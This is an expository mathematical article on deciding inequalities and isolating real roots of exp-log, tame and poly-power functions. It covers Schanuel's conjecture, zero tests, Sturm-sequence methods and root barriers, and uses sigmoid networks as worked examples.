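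The sigmoid is concave for x ≥ 0, so a short calculus proof shows that it lies on or below its tangent at x = 1 throughout that range. However, the procedure does not accept this sentence as input, because the tangent's height and slope at the point of contact, e/(1 + e) and e/(1 + e)², are irrational. Rounding them to rationals makes the sentence valid input, but the procedure then decides a slightly different inequality.

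## How are real roots found when exponentials and logarithms are nested?

When one sigmoid neuron feeds another, an exponential ends up inside an exponent. For example, the output σ(4σ(x) − 2) contains e^(4σ(x) − 2), and σ(x) contains e^x. This function is not a ratio of polynomials in x and e^x, so the procedure based on Lindemann's theorem does not apply to it. *Real root isolation for exp-log functions* (Strzeboński, 2008) gives a procedure for functions with exponentials and logarithms nested to any depth. It isolates their real roots by finding disjoint intervals that each contain exactly one root and together contain them all. However, the proof that it always stops assumes Schanuel's conjecture.

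### Exp-log functions

An exp-log function is a function of one real variable x, built from x and rational constants using arithmetic, exponentials and natural logarithms in any order and to any depth. The class includes x^x, which equals e^(x ln x), as well as √x, x^√2 and ln(ln x). It also includes every sigmoid network with one input, rational weights and any number of layers.

*Real root isolation for exp–log–arctan functions* (Strzeboński, 2012) adds the arctangent and allows other real constants. The other inverse trigonometric functions can be written with the arctangent; for example, arcsin x = arctan(x/√(1 − x²)) for x between −1 and 1. Division needs no separate rule, because 1/x equals x·e^(−ln(x²)).

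A logarithm is defined only where its argument is positive, so an exp-log function can have gaps in its domain. Finding the domain of a logarithm can therefore require isolating the roots of its argument. For example, ln(x² − e^x) is defined only for x below about −0.7035, the root of x² − e^x. A sum or product is defined where both parts are, and f(g(x)) is defined where g(x) lies in the domain of f.

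### Derivatives that become simpler

Repeated differentiation removes one power of e^x after another from a polynomial in x and e^x, but this does not work for nested exponentials. The derivative of e^(e^x) is e^x·e^(e^x), and each further derivative brings in a higher power of e^x.

The remedy is to multiply by a suitable function before each differentiation. *Reachability Analysis of Linear System* traces Strzeboński's procedure to a generalised Budan–Fourier theorem. The classical theorem, as stated in Wolfram's *The Budan-Fourier Theorem*, uses the list p, p′, p″ and so on, made up of a polynomial and its successive derivatives. Let V(a) be the number of sign changes in this list at a. Then the number of roots of p between a and b is V(a) − V(b), or smaller by an even number. This is because a function and its derivative have opposite signs just to the left of a root and equal signs just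 to the right, so one sign change disappears at the root.

This reasoning uses only signs, so it also works for a more general sequence. On a given interval, let f₀ = f, and let each f_(i+1) have the same sign as the derivative of g_i·f_i, where g_i is some positive function. The sequence ends with a function that has no roots in the interval. Since g_i·f_i has the same roots as f_i, f_(i+1) still has a root between any two roots of f_i, by Rolle's theorem.

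One way to build such a sequence is to remove the exponentials and logarithms from the outside inwards. Let t be an outermost one, and clear denominators so that

f = a₀ + a₁t + … + a_m t^m,

where the coefficients a_k do not contain t. If t = e^h, dividing by a₀ turns the first term into 1, which disappears on differentiation. The coefficient of e^(kh) becomes (a_k/a₀)′ + k·h′·(a_k/a₀), which again does not contain t. Every remaining term contains e^h, so dividing by e^h lowers the highest power by one. If t = ln h, one divides by a_m instead. The derivative of t^m is m·t^(m−1)·h′/h, so the highest power again falls by one.

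After at most m rounds, t is gone and the next exponential or logarithm takes its place. The coefficients can become much larger along the way, but they never contain a new exponential or logarithm, so the sequence is finite. It ends with a ratio of polynomials in x, whose roots can be found by standard methods.

The algorithm can divide by a₀ only where a₀ is not zero. Because a₀ contains fewer exponentials and logarithms than f, the algorithm can first isolate the roots of a₀, then cut the line at those points and build a separate sequence on each piece. Where a₀ is negative, it divides by −a₀. This argument also proves, without any conjecture, that an exp-log function has only finitely many roots unless it is zero on a whole interval. For example, x − e^(½·ln(x²)) equals x − |x|, which is zero for every positive x. The algorithm can recognise this case by checking whether the derivative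 of f/a₀ is zero throughout an interval. If it is, f/a₀ is constant there, and its value at one rational point shows whether that constant is zero.

### Isolating the roots

The algorithm first finds the domain. It isolates the roots of the innermost logarithms' arguments, keeps the intervals where those arguments are positive, and then repeats this for the next logarithms outwards. On each interval of the domain, it builds a sequence as above and works backwards through it, using the roots of f_(i+1) to isolate those of f_i, as in the case of a single exponential.

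This requires the sign of f_i at the roots of f_(i+1) and near the ends of the interval. An end can be infinite or a point c where the function is undefined. Substituting x = c + 1/s or x = c − 1/s turns the second case into one about large s, so for the ends it is enough to determine signs at infinity.

G. H. Hardy showed that exp-log functions do not oscillate at infinity. In Joris van der Hoeven's terms, their germs at infinity form a totally ordered field, where two functions have the same germ if they agree for all sufficiently large x. Every exp-log function is therefore eventually positive, eventually negative or eventually zero, but substituting a large number does not reliably show which. The function e^(x + e^(−x)) − e^x tends to 1, yet at x = 100 both terms are about 2.7 × 10⁴³ and first differ in the 44th digit.

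Symbolic expansion avoids this cancellation. Strzeboński's later paper on a related problem, *Asymptotic Solutions of Polynomial Equations with Exp-Log Coefficients* (2019), relies on the theory of "most rapidly varying" subexpressions. In the example, setting w = e^(−x), which tends to 0, turns the function into (e^w − 1)/w = 1 + w/2 + …, so the limit is 1. In harder cases, the leading coefficient still depends on x but varies more slowly than the original function, and the same step applies to it. This method too needs a zero test, to check whether a leading coefficient is zero.

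### A neuron fed by another neuron

Let N(x) = σ(4σ(x) − 2). At x = 0, the inner neuron outputs 1/2, so the outer neuron's pre-activation is 0 and N(0) = 1/2. By the chain rule, the slope of N at 0 is 1/4 · 4 · 1/4 = 1/4. The line 1/2 + x/4, which is tangent to the sigmoid at 0, is therefore tangent to N as well. Suppose we want to decide whether

N(x) ≤ 1/2 + x/4 for all x ≥ 0.

Write E for e^(4σ(x) − 2), so that N = E/(1 + E). Multiplying the inequality by 4(1 + E), which is positive, turns it into

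F(x) = (x + 2) + (x − 2)E ≥ 0.

The outermost exponential is E, and the coefficient without it is x + 2. This is positive for x > −2, so we can divide by it there and get

G(x) = 1 + E·(x − 2)/(x + 2).

The derivative of E is 4σ′(x)·E, and σ′(x) = e^x/(1 + e^x)². Differentiating G and multiplying by the positive factor (x + 2)²/(4E) leaves 1 + (x² − 4)·σ′(x), which no longer contains E. Dividing this by σ′(x), which is also positive, gives

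K(x) = x² − 2 + e^x + e^(−x).

Only one level of exponentials is left. The second derivative of K is 2 + e^x + e^(−x), which is always positive, so K′(x) = 2x + e^x − e^(−x) is strictly increasing and its only root is 0. K therefore has its minimum at 0, where its value is 0 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 0, so G is strictly increasing for x > −2. Since G(0) = 1 − e⁰ = 0, G is positive for x > 0, and the inequality is true. Every zero test here is at x = 0, where all the exponents are 0, so the result does not depend on any conjecture.

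For the flatter line 1/2 + x/5, the same steps lead to

G(x) = 1 + E·(2x − 5)/(2x + 5) and K(x) = 4x² − 15 + 5e^x + 5e^(−x).

Now K is negative at 0 and has two roots, at about ±0.7360. Let r be the positive root. Numerical evaluation gives G(r) ≈ −0.103. As x grows, σ(x) tends to 1 and E tends to e², so G tends to the positive value 1 + e². G therefore has exactly one root beyond r, at about 1.277. G is also zero at x = 0. The inequality fails between these two roots because G is negative there.

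### Where the procedure needs Schanuel's conjecture

The sign of G(r) was easy to find because G(r) is not zero. Lindemann's theorem could not have ruled out a tie in advance, because the outer neuron adds a second exponent. The calculation involves four numbers, r, e^r, u = 4σ(r) − 2 and e^u. The definition of u and the equation K(r) = 0 give two polynomial relations between them, and G(r) = 0 would give a third. As in the case of two exponentiated variables, it takes Schanuel's conjecture to exclude the third, and the conjecture applies when r and u are linearly independent over the rationals. (If one were a rational multiple of the other, r and e^r would both be algebraic, which Lindemann's theorem forbids for r ≠ 0.)

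*Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) uses the conjecture in a similar way for deeper networks, specifically graph neural networks. It goes through the layers one at a time and shows that, if the conjecture is true, certain exponentials from different layers satisfy no polynomial relation with rational coefficients.

In general, the algorithm cannot replace r with a formula. *The Exponential World* (2021) defines the elementary numbers as those that can be obtained from 0 using arithmetic, exponentials and logarithms, and proves, assuming Schanuel's conjecture, that the real root of z + e^z = 0 is not one of them. The algorithm therefore has to represent this root, about −0.5671, by the equation and an isolating interval.

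Strzeboński uses a zero test by Richardson to decide whether f_i(r) = 0 for a number r given in this way. The test requires r to be a simple root of some exp-log function. The derivative sequence contains such a function, because a root of f_(i+1) with multiplicity m is a simple root of f_(i+m). Introducing a new variable for each exponential and logarithm then makes r part of an isolated, non-singular solution of a system of polynomial equations and equations of the form y = e^z.

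Richardson's test computes more and more digits of a number, in case it is not zero, and searches for algebraic relations that would force it to be zero. According to *Calcium* (2020), which describes a library for exact computation with real and complex numbers, Schanuel's conjecture implies that every relation between elementary numbers arises from a few familiar sources, alone or in combination. These are linear relations between logarithms, such as ln 6 = ln 2 + ln 3, multiplicative relations between exponentials, such as e^(1+√2) = e·e^√2, and algebraic functions that vanish identically, as in √((ln 2)²) = ln 2.

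When Richardson's test stops, its answer is correct whether or not the conjecture is true. If it ran forever, its input would contain a counterexample to the conjecture. So Strzeboński's procedure never gives a wrong list of roots, and the conjecture is needed only to guarantee that it stops. A run that meets no ties, such as the calculation of G(r), doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### When the zero test does not finish

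Even a test that is certain to stop can take too long. *Calcium* gives the example of e^(−e^(−e^N)), which never equals 1. For N = 10, its decimal point is followed by more than 9,500 nines, and for N = 20 by more than 200 million. Van der Hoeven notes that the computation needed for plain floating-point evaluation of nested exponentials grows faster than any iterated exponential, and proposes combining it with asymptotic expansions. Expansions help when the near-cancellation has a formal cause, as it does here, but not when two unrelated numbers happen to be very close.

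Witness conjectures propose limits on how many digits must be checked to decide whether an expression is zero. The limits depend on the expression's length n and apply only if exponentials are taken of numbers between −1 and 1, which excludes tall towers of exponentials. The most optimistic conjecture is that a number of digits proportional to n is always enough, but van der Hoeven showed in *Counterexamples to Witness Conjectures* that this is false. A program that declares a number to be zero after checking a few hundred digits has therefore not proved that it is zero.

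Implementations have to limit the work they do to test whether a number is zero. *Calcium* uses an incomplete version of Richardson's test, which can fail to find a relation if, for example, the number contains an unsimplified exponential of a logarithm. The library can then return "unknown". Mathematica, a commercial computer algebra system, limits how many extra digits it computes. If its equation solver, Reduce, cannot decide within its limits whether a number is zero, it can treat the number as zero and print a warning, in which case its answer is not a proof.

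Multiple roots cause the same problem. Wolfram's *Mathematica 7, Johannes Kepler and Transcendental Roots* (2008) says that distinguishing a multiple root from several close single roots can require unlimited precision. Mathematica represents a root by the function and a number whose precision specifies a small region around it. Wolfram's documentation page for these objects, *Root*, warns that a supposed multiple root may be a cluster of distinct roots that separate at higher precision. Its example is (sin x − 1)² + 10⁻²⁰⁰, which has no real roots but has complex roots extremely close to π/2. Wolfram's feature list nevertheless advertises "fully validated root sets" for all equations with elementary functions.

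### Sines with bounded arguments

Sine and cosine are not exp-log functions of a real variable, or even exp-log-arctan functions, because they have infinitely many roots. Strzeboński's *Real root isolation for tame elementary functions* (2009) adds them, provided their arguments stay within a bounded range. For example, sin(10/(1 + x²)) is allowed on the whole real line because its argument is always between 0 and 10. The function sin x is allowed for x between 0 and 100 but not for all real x, and sin(1/x) is not allowed near 0.

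When the argument of a sine is bounded, it can reach only finitely many of the sine's zeros. In the equation sin(10/(1 + x²)) = 0, the argument is greater than 0 and at most 10, a range in which the sine is zero only at π, 2π and 3π. The equation therefore splits into 10/(1 + x²) = kπ for k = 1, 2 and 3. Each of these has two solutions, giving six roots at about ±0.25, ±0.77 and ±1.48. By contrast, sin x has infinitely many roots on the whole line, so no finite list of intervals could isolate them, and it has no definite sign at infinity.

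*Isolating Bounded and Unbounded Real Roots of a Mixed Trigonometric-Polynomial* (2023) reports that Strzeboński's method for this class uses "false derivatives" instead of ordinary ones. It also notes that polynomials in x, sin x and cos x, such as 2x·sin x + 1, usually fall outside both of Strzeboński's classes when x ranges over all real numbers.

Laczkovich's *Elementary functions* shows that restricting the search for roots to an interval matters. Assuming Schanuel's conjecture, an algorithm can decide whether sums and products of 1, x, sin(xⁿ) and cos(xⁿ) have a root in a given interval. On the whole line, the question is undecidable for a class with nested sines, the sums and products of 1, x, sin(xⁿ) and sin(x·sin(xⁿ)). When Laczkovich wrote, this was the smallest class for which the question was known to be undecidable.

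### Solutions of linear differential equations

Some oscillating functions are tractable on an unbounded interval. Solutions of linear differential equations with constant coefficients, such as the damped oscillation e^(−t)·cos 3t, are sums of terms, each a polynomial times an exponential with a real or complex exponent. Chonev and colleagues study the Zero Problem for these functions, which asks whether a given solution has a root in a given interval with rational or infinite endpoints.

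On a bounded interval, a real-valued solution is a tame function. A root where the solution changes sign is easy to confirm, but the solution may touch zero without crossing it, as 1 − cos t does at 2π. Chonev and colleagues need Schanuel's conjecture to decide such cases.

On an unbounded interval, the first step is to decide whether the function has infinitely many roots. For equations of order at most 8, this can be decided without assuming any unproven conjecture. If there are only finitely many roots, computing a bound on the largest one reduces the search to a bounded interval. Extending the results to higher orders is expected to be very difficult.

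D'Aquino and Eterović cite an example by H. L. Montgomery of two sums of exponentials whose values become arbitrarily close along a sequence of points but are not equal at any of them. They also prove, assuming Schanuel's conjecture, that if two such functions have infinitely many common zeros, some third function of the same type vanishes at exactly those points.

### Powers with algebraic exponents

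Poly-powers are polynomials, such as x^√2 − 3x + 1, whose exponents can be any real algebraic numbers. They are exp-log functions for x > 0, because x^√2 = e^(√2·ln x). *Positive root isolation for poly-powers* (2016) gives separate algorithms for them.

This example is a polynomial in x and x^√2, and the algorithms are unconditional for such simple poly-powers. They rely on the Gelfond–Schneider theorem, which states that a^b is transcendental if a and b are algebraic, a is neither 0 nor 1, and b is irrational. Two coprime polynomials in x and x^√2 can have a common positive root r only if r and r^√2 are both algebraic, so r must be 1. Lindemann's theorem plays the same role for e^x, where the exceptional point is 0.

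If the exponents include 1, √2 and √3, a common root r gives only two relations among the three numbers r, r^√2 and r^√3. All three could be transcendental, so the Gelfond–Schneider theorem is no longer enough. Schanuel's conjecture would exclude a common root other than 1, and the algorithm for this case depends on that conjecture.

*Reachability Analysis of Linear System* isolates the roots in the harder case by differentiating until at most two terms remain and then working backwards as before. In the example, one differentiation leaves √2·x^(√2−1) − 3, whose only root is (3/√2)^(1/(√2−1)), about 6.14. The original function is positive near 0, about −4.4 at this point and positive for large x, so it has two positive roots, at about 0.44 and 13.3.

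### Systems with more variables

Strzeboński later used root isolation to extend cylindrical decomposition to systems of equations and inequalities in several variables. The first variable, x, may occur in exp-log or tame functions, but the others may occur only in polynomials. The method accepts several different functions of x in the same system, including nested ones, whereas the procedures of McCallum and Weispfenning allow one transcendental function at a time.

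The algorithm follows the phases of ordinary cylindrical algebraic decomposition. It eliminates the polynomial variables, treating each transcendental function of x as a coefficient, and then isolates the roots of the remaining functions in x alone. When it adds the other variables back, it must handle polynomials with coefficients such as ln 3 or e^(e²). According to Wolfram, Mathematica's cylindrical decomposition function accepts exact transcendental numbers as coefficients.

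Eliminating y from the equation y² + xy + ln x = 0, where x > 0, produces the discriminant x² − 4·ln x. Its derivative, 2x − 4/x, has one positive root, √2, where the discriminant reaches its minimum of 2 − 2·ln 2, about 0.61. The discriminant is therefore always positive, so the equation has two real solutions for y at every positive x.

Mathematica's Reduce applies these methods to equations and inequalities, and can solve nested examples such as e^(2e^x) − ln(x² + 1) − 20x = 11 over all real numbers. Wolfram's *Solve an Equation Involving Exp and Log over the Reals* demonstrates it on e^x/(1 + x) − x²·ln x = 0, which has two solutions, at about 1.896 and 6.254. For other analytic functions, Reduce works in a bounded region. It counts the roots there with methods from complex analysis, approximates them, and uses interval arithmetic to prove that a small region around each approximation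 contains only one root.

Strzeboński (2012) includes experiments with an implementation and analyses the procedure's complexity, both in general and for sparse polynomials, which have few terms but can have a very high degree. The generalised derivatives help greatly with sparse polynomials. One example in the Mathematica documentation is x^1000001 − 5x² + 1 = 0. The ordinary sequence of derivatives would have more than a million members, but differentiating once, dividing by x and differentiating again leaves a single power of x, which is zero only at x = 0. It is then easy to work back to the three real roots, at about −0.447, 0.447 and 1.0000014.

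## Which exponential fragments can be decided with a known bound on the running time?

Bounding the running time requires an explicit lower limit on the difference between two numbers, which neither Lindemann's theorem nor Schanuel's conjecture gives. Number theorists have proved such limits for two relevant cases, comparing an algebraic number with the exponential of another algebraic number and evaluating an integer polynomial at a fixed number such as e or π. Each has led to a decision procedure with a proven bound on its running time that doesn't depend on any conjecture.

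### Counting roots instead of locating them

An E-polynomial in one variable is a function f(x) = F(x, e^(h(x))), where F and h are polynomials with integer coefficients and h is not constant. The exponent can be a polynomial such as x² − 3x, but there is only one exponential. María Laura Barbagallo, Gabriela Jeronimo and Juan Sabia developed a procedure for this class in *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions*. They note that earlier methods isolate the roots of transcendental functions by repeatedly halving intervals, and that the running time of this step seems difficult to estimate. Their method counts roots with Sturm sequences.

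For an ordinary polynomial p, the Sturm sequence begins with p and p′ and continues with the negated remainders of successive divisions. The number of sign changes in the sequence at a, minus the number at b, is the number of roots between a and b. *Zero counting for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* (2015) adapts this to E-polynomials. The derivative of an E-polynomial f is also a polynomial in x and e^(h(x)), so the algorithm can write Y for the exponential and divide f′ by f as polynomials in Y, with polynomials in x as coefficients. To avoid fractions, it multiplies by leading coefficients, which may change sign as x varies. It therefore cuts the line at the roots of these coefficients and uses a separate sequence on each piece. Every cut is a root of an integer polynomial, so it is algebraic.

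The function f(x) = x² − e^x shows how this works. Its derivative is 2x − e^x, so

f′(x) = f(x) + (2x − x²).

The division stops at the last term, which contains no exponential. At a root of f, the derivative equals 2x − x², so the sequence consists of f and 2x − x², with cuts at 0 and 2.

- For very negative x the signs are + and −, which is one change. Just to the left of 0 they are − and −, which is none. So there is one negative root.
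- Between 0 and 2 the signs are − and + at both ends, so there is no root.
- Beyond 2 the signs are − and − at both ends, so there is no root there either.

The cuts are not roots, since f(0) = −1 and f(2) = 4 − e². Repeated differentiation gave the same result but used the transcendental number ln 2. Here the algorithm evaluates f only at 0, at 2 and at infinity.

The tangent inequality for the sigmoid is even easier. It says that g(x) = 2 + x + (x − 2)e^x is never negative for x ≥ 0. Eliminating e^x from g and g′ gives

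(x − 2)²g′ = (x − 1)(x − 2)g + x²(2 − x),

so the second function in the sequence is x²(2 − x) and the cuts are again 0 and 2. Just to the right of 0, g is positive, because g, g′ and g″ are zero at 0 and the third derivative is 1. At x = 2 the exponential drops out and g(2) = 4. For large x, g is positive as well. The number of sign changes is therefore the same at both ends of each piece (none between 0 and 2, one beyond 2), so g has no positive root and the inequality holds. The whole calculation uses integer arithmetic.

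### Signs at algebraic points

The algorithm must determine the sign of G(α, e^(h(α))) at an algebraic number α. By Lindemann's theorem, this value is zero only if all coefficients of G(α, Y) are zero, or if h(α) = 0 and G(α, 1) = 0. Both conditions involve only algebraic numbers. When the degrees are at most d, the algorithm can check both conditions for all roots of a given polynomial in about d³ log³ d operations on rational numbers.

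Finding the sign of a non-zero value takes much more computation. The algorithm first computes a polynomial M(Y) whose roots include every y with G(α, y) = 0. It then finds the two neighbouring real roots of M that e^(h(α)) lies between, and picks a rational number w between the same two roots. Since G(α, y) cannot change sign between them, G(α, w) has the same sign as G(α, e^(h(α))).

To find the gap, the algorithm compares e^β with an algebraic number λ, where β = h(α). If the degrees of β and λ are at most θ and their heights at most ν, then

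|e^β − λ| > exp(−2⁴² θ⁶ ln(ν + e^e)(ln ν + ln ln ν)).

The height of an algebraic number is the largest absolute value of a coefficient in its minimal polynomial, the irreducible integer polynomial that has it as a root. This inequality replaces the oracle that procedures for more general functions assume.

The constant is so large that, when we compare e² with 4 to find the sign of f(2) as above, the inequality guarantees only that the two numbers differ by more than a decimal with over nine trillion zeros after the point. They actually differ in the first digit, so a program that raises its precision step by step could stop there, and the full figure matters only for the worst-case analysis.

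With this subroutine, the algorithm counts the roots of f in a closed interval in (2dH)^(O(d⁶)) operations, where d bounds the degrees of F and h, and H bounds the absolute values of their coefficients. For the function g in the tangent inequality, d and H are both 2. Even if the constant factor hidden in O(d⁶) is 1, the bound is 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷ operations, although the calculation takes only a few lines by hand.

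The Sturm sequence also limits the number of roots. If F has degree n in x and m in the exponential, and h has degree δ, then f has at most

(m + 1)(2m² − m)(4n + δ − 1)

roots. For n = 10, m = 3 and h(x) = x this is 2,400, far above the limit of 43 that follows from repeated differentiation. The advantage is that it remains polynomial when h has a higher degree. In that case each differentiation brings in a factor h′, and the known limit on the length of the derivative sequence grows exponentially.

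### From counting roots to deciding sentences

To decide a formula, the algorithm must also determine the signs of other functions at the roots of f, which it does with Tarski queries. The Tarski query of f for g is the number of roots of f where g is positive minus the number where g is negative. The algorithm computes it with a slightly modified Sturm sequence. The queries for 1, g and g² give three linear equations for the numbers of roots where g is positive, negative and zero. For f = x² − e^x and g = x, these queries equal 1, −1 and 1, so f has one root and it is negative.

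Formulas with strict inequalities can also be true between roots. To test these intervals, the algorithm multiplies all the functions in the formula and differentiates the product. By Rolle's theorem, the derivative has a root between any two neighbouring roots of the product, so the algorithm uses the derivative's roots as sample points. The signs of the functions at plus and minus infinity cover the intervals beyond the outermost roots. Deciding whether some x satisfies a formula with s functions takes (2dH)^(O(s⁷d⁶)) operations, plus a term proportional to the length of the formula.

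The multivariate version allows polynomials in x₁, …, xₙ and one exponential e^(h(x₁, …, xₙ)). As in the one-variable procedure, it replaces the exponent with a new variable z and eliminates the other variables. It then decides the resulting formula in z and e^z. For a single block of "there exists" quantifiers, *Decision problem for a class of univariate Pfaffian functions* bounds the running time by (2dH)^((sd)^(O(n))), which is doubly exponential in the number of variables.

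The same two steps would also bound the running time for deciding all sentences whose outermost variable, x, is the only exponentiated one. The inner variables can be eliminated for any mixture of quantifiers, which always leaves a formula in x and e^x. With alternating quantifiers, the polynomials in that formula can have doubly exponential degree, so the bound on the total running time becomes triply exponential. The procedure implemented in Redlog works differently, so this bound applies to the problem but not to that procedure.

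### Thom encodings

A program that works with algebraic numbers needs a way to specify a particular root of a polynomial. It can use an isolating interval or a Thom encoding, which identifies a root of p by the signs of p′, p″ and all further derivatives at that root. No two roots of the same polynomial share a Thom encoding. For example, x² − 2 has derivatives 2x and 2, so √2 has the encoding (+, +) and −√2 has (−, +).

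Barbagallo, Jeronimo and Sabia extend this to E-polynomials using the modified differentiation of McCallum and Weispfenning, which divides out powers of the exponential where possible. The function 5 + 2x + (2x − 5)e^x, from the earlier comparison of the sigmoid with the line 1/2 + x/5, has roots at 0 and at about ±1.776. Its modified derivatives are 2 + (2x − 3)e^x, 2x − 1 and 2. The signs of these derivatives at the three roots, from left to right, give the encodings (+, −, +), (−, −, +) and (+, +, +).

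The signs also determine the order of the roots. Comparing two roots requires the last position where their encodings differ. If the next sign, which they share, is positive, the root with the larger sign at the differing position is the larger root; if it is negative, the order is reversed. The first two encodings above differ only in the first position, and the next sign is negative, so the root with the minus sign, 0, is larger than −1.776. When h has degree 1, computing all the encodings takes (2dH)^(O(d²²)) operations.

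Arithmetic with these roots is a problem because the sum of two of them may not be a root of any function in the class. For example, ln 2 + 1 and ln 2 + √2 are both sums of roots of polynomials in x and e^x, but at least one of them is not itself such a root. If both were, e and e^√2 would each satisfy a polynomial equation whose coefficients depend only on ln 2 and algebraic numbers. There would then be a polynomial relation between e and e^√2, which contradicts Weierstrass's generalisation of Lindemann's theorem.

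### Integer powers of a fixed number

Formulas in the second fragment can contain polynomials, a fixed positive number ξ, and the condition "x is an integer power of ξ", which holds for ξ⁻¹, 1, ξ, ξ² and so on. They cannot contain e^x for real x. With ξ = e, for example, a formula can state that some integer power u of e satisfies u² − 12u + 34 < 0. This is true, since u = e² gives about −0.07.

Lou van den Dries proved in 1986 that the full first-order theory of the real numbers with a predicate for the integer powers of ξ is decidable for ξ = 2. Jeremy Avigad and Yimu Yin later gave an explicit method of quantifier elimination, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time, even for removing a single variable. Philipp Hieronymi showed that the theory becomes undecidable when formulas can refer to the integer powers of both 2 and 3, or of any other pair of bases whose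 only common power is 1. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti obtained much better running-time bounds for one base by allowing only "there exists" quantifiers.

Their algorithm assumes ξ > 1 and writes every real variable x as u·v, where u is an integer power of ξ and v is either 0 or has absolute value at least 1 and below ξ. With ξ = 2, for instance, 11 = 8 · 1.375 and −0.3 = 1/4 · (−1.2). "x is an integer power of ξ" then simply becomes v = 1. The variables v are ordinary real numbers, so polynomial quantifier elimination can remove them, with ξ treated as a free variable. What remains is a polynomial formula whose variables range only over the powers of ξ. (If ξ is below 1, the algorithm uses 1/ξ instead.)

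There are still infinitely many powers to try, but by the small-witness property, a formula that has a solution has one whose exponents come from a finite, computable set. We can see why by fixing all the variables except u. The real values of u that satisfy the formula then form finitely many intervals, whose ends are roots of polynomials in the formula. An interval that contains a power of ξ contains one next to an end, unless it includes all positive numbers, in which case u = 1 works. In the example, the interval runs from 6 − √2 ≈ 4.59 to 6 + √2 ≈ 7.41, and e² ≈ 7.39 is the largest power of e below its upper end.

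The algorithm has to describe these neighbouring powers without knowing the values of the other variables. At a root of a polynomial, the terms add to zero, so at least two must be comparable in size. Comparing them shows that some power of u equals ξ^g times a product of powers of the other variables, where g is an integer from a finite range. Substituting this removes u, and repeating this step removes the other variables one by one. Working backwards through the substitutions gives the list of exponents to try.

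The range for g depends on how much the terms can cancel. Two distinct powers of 2 differ by at least half of the larger one. For a general base, ξ^a − ξ^b equals ξ^b(ξ^(a−b) − 1), which can be tiny if ξ is barely above 1. Coefficients that are polynomials in ξ can also be close to zero, for less obvious reasons. The algorithm therefore needs a lower bound on the absolute values of integer polynomials at ξ when they are non-zero.

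### Root barriers

Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti call such a limit a root barrier. It is a function B(d, h) such that every integer polynomial p of degree d, with largest coefficient h in absolute value, satisfies either p(ξ) = 0 or

|p(ξ)| ≥ e^(−B(d, h)).

The bound for a + b√2 derived at the start gives a root barrier for √2 when d = 1. After choosing exponents for all the variables, the algorithm only has to find the signs of polynomials at ξ. A root barrier makes this final step possible, because approximating each value to within half the barrier is enough to find its sign. This takes polynomial time if the digits of ξ can be computed in polynomial time and B is a polynomial in d and ln h.

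For transcendental numbers, number theorists usually speak of transcendence measures. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti take theirs mainly from a 1978 paper by Michel Waldschmidt. The measure for π is

B(d, h) = 2⁴⁰ d(ln h + d ln d)(1 + ln d), for h ≥ 16.

For d = 1, this means that |aπ + b| is at least h^(−2⁴⁰). A famous near miss, 113π − 355, is about −3 × 10⁻⁵, so its absolute value is far above this bound. The looseness of the bound does not affect the theoretical result, which only requires a barrier of the form c(d + ln h)^k, with ln h rounded up.

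The exponent k has a large effect on the running time. For a formula with n variables, degree D − 2 and coefficients up to H, the exponents that the algorithm has to try are at most

(2^c ln H)^(D^(32n²) · k^(D^(8n)))

in absolute value, again with ln H rounded up and H taken to be at least 8. Algebraic numbers have a barrier with k = 1, so the factor k^(D^(8n)) is 1. The known barriers for e and π have k > 1, and this factor adds another level of exponential growth. The results for existential sentences are as follows.

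| Fixed number ξ | Proven bound |
|---|---|
| Natural number | Nondeterministic exponential time |
| Algebraic number | Exponential space |
| π, e^π, e^η, α^η, ln α or ln α/ln β, with α, β, η algebraic and α, β > 1 | Triply exponential time |
| Any other computable transcendental number | Decidable, no bound |

Nondeterministic exponential time means an algorithm can confirm a correctly guessed solution in exponential time. The form e^η includes the number e, since η can be 1.

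The exponential-space result uses repeated squaring because the exponents can be too large to write out ξ^g as a product of ξ's. New variables with x₀ = ξ and x_(i+1) = x_i² represent ξ, ξ², ξ⁴ and so on, and any ξ^g is a product of some of these or their inverses. An algebraic ξ can be defined as the root of an integer polynomial in a known interval, so the whole formula becomes an ordinary polynomial sentence of exponential length, which an algorithm can decide in space polynomial in that length. This method doesn't work for e or π, because no polynomial equation with integer coefficients defines them.

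The bound for natural numbers is the newest of these results. Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti announced an exponential-time bound for integer bases in their 2025 conference paper. The journal version of 16 November 2026 proves the weaker bound in the table.

The last row needs no barrier, because if ξ is transcendental, computing enough digits reveals the sign of any non-zero polynomial at ξ. But the algorithm must be given the fact that ξ is transcendental, because it cannot determine this from a program that produces the digits of ξ. When it is unknown whether a computable number is transcendental, a correct decision procedure still exists, but we don't know which one it is.

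### Sentences that mention e as a constant

Because the language includes ξ, the method is also useful for sentences without the condition about integer powers. To decide a polynomial sentence that mentions e, the algorithm replaces e with a free variable y and eliminates all the quantified variables. This leaves a combination of polynomial inequalities in y, which the sign test evaluates at y = e. The quantifiers can alternate in this case, since ordinary elimination handles any mixture of them.

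Handling roots of e takes little extra work. The number e^(1/D) is the positive solution of x^D = e, so a sentence can introduce it as one more quantified variable. A later section uses this constant to encode some sigmoid networks.

One application is to stochastic games, in which two players and chance move a token between finitely many states, each with a reward. One player tries to maximise the total reward X and the other to minimise it. Under entropic risk, a strategy's value is −(1/η)·ln E[e^(−ηX)], where E is the expected value and η > 0 is the degree of risk aversion. If X is 0 or 2 with equal probability and η = 1, the average reward is 1 but the entropic value is about 0.57, because uncertainty lowers it.

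The threshold problem is to decide whether the value is at least a given rational number t. For t = 1/2 in this example, the condition is (1 + e⁻²)/2 ≤ e^(−1/2). Substituting y = e^(−1/2) gives 1 + y⁴ ≤ 2y, which is true because the left side is about 1.135 and the right side is about 1.213. The two sides cannot be equal because y is transcendental.

Christel Baier, Krishnendu Chatterjee, Tobias Meggendorfer and Jakob Piribauer showed in 2023 that the general problem leads to a system of polynomial equations and inequalities of this kind, with one variable per state. To decide it when the base is e, they used Macintyre and Wilkie's theorem and so had to assume Schanuel's conjecture. But the system never exponentiates a variable, and its only exponentials are e^(−η) and its rational powers, so Gallego-Hernández and Mansutti could apply elimination followed by the sign test. They proved, without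 assuming any conjecture, that the problem can be decided in exponential time for every fixed algebraic η, and that it is still decidable when η is part of the input.

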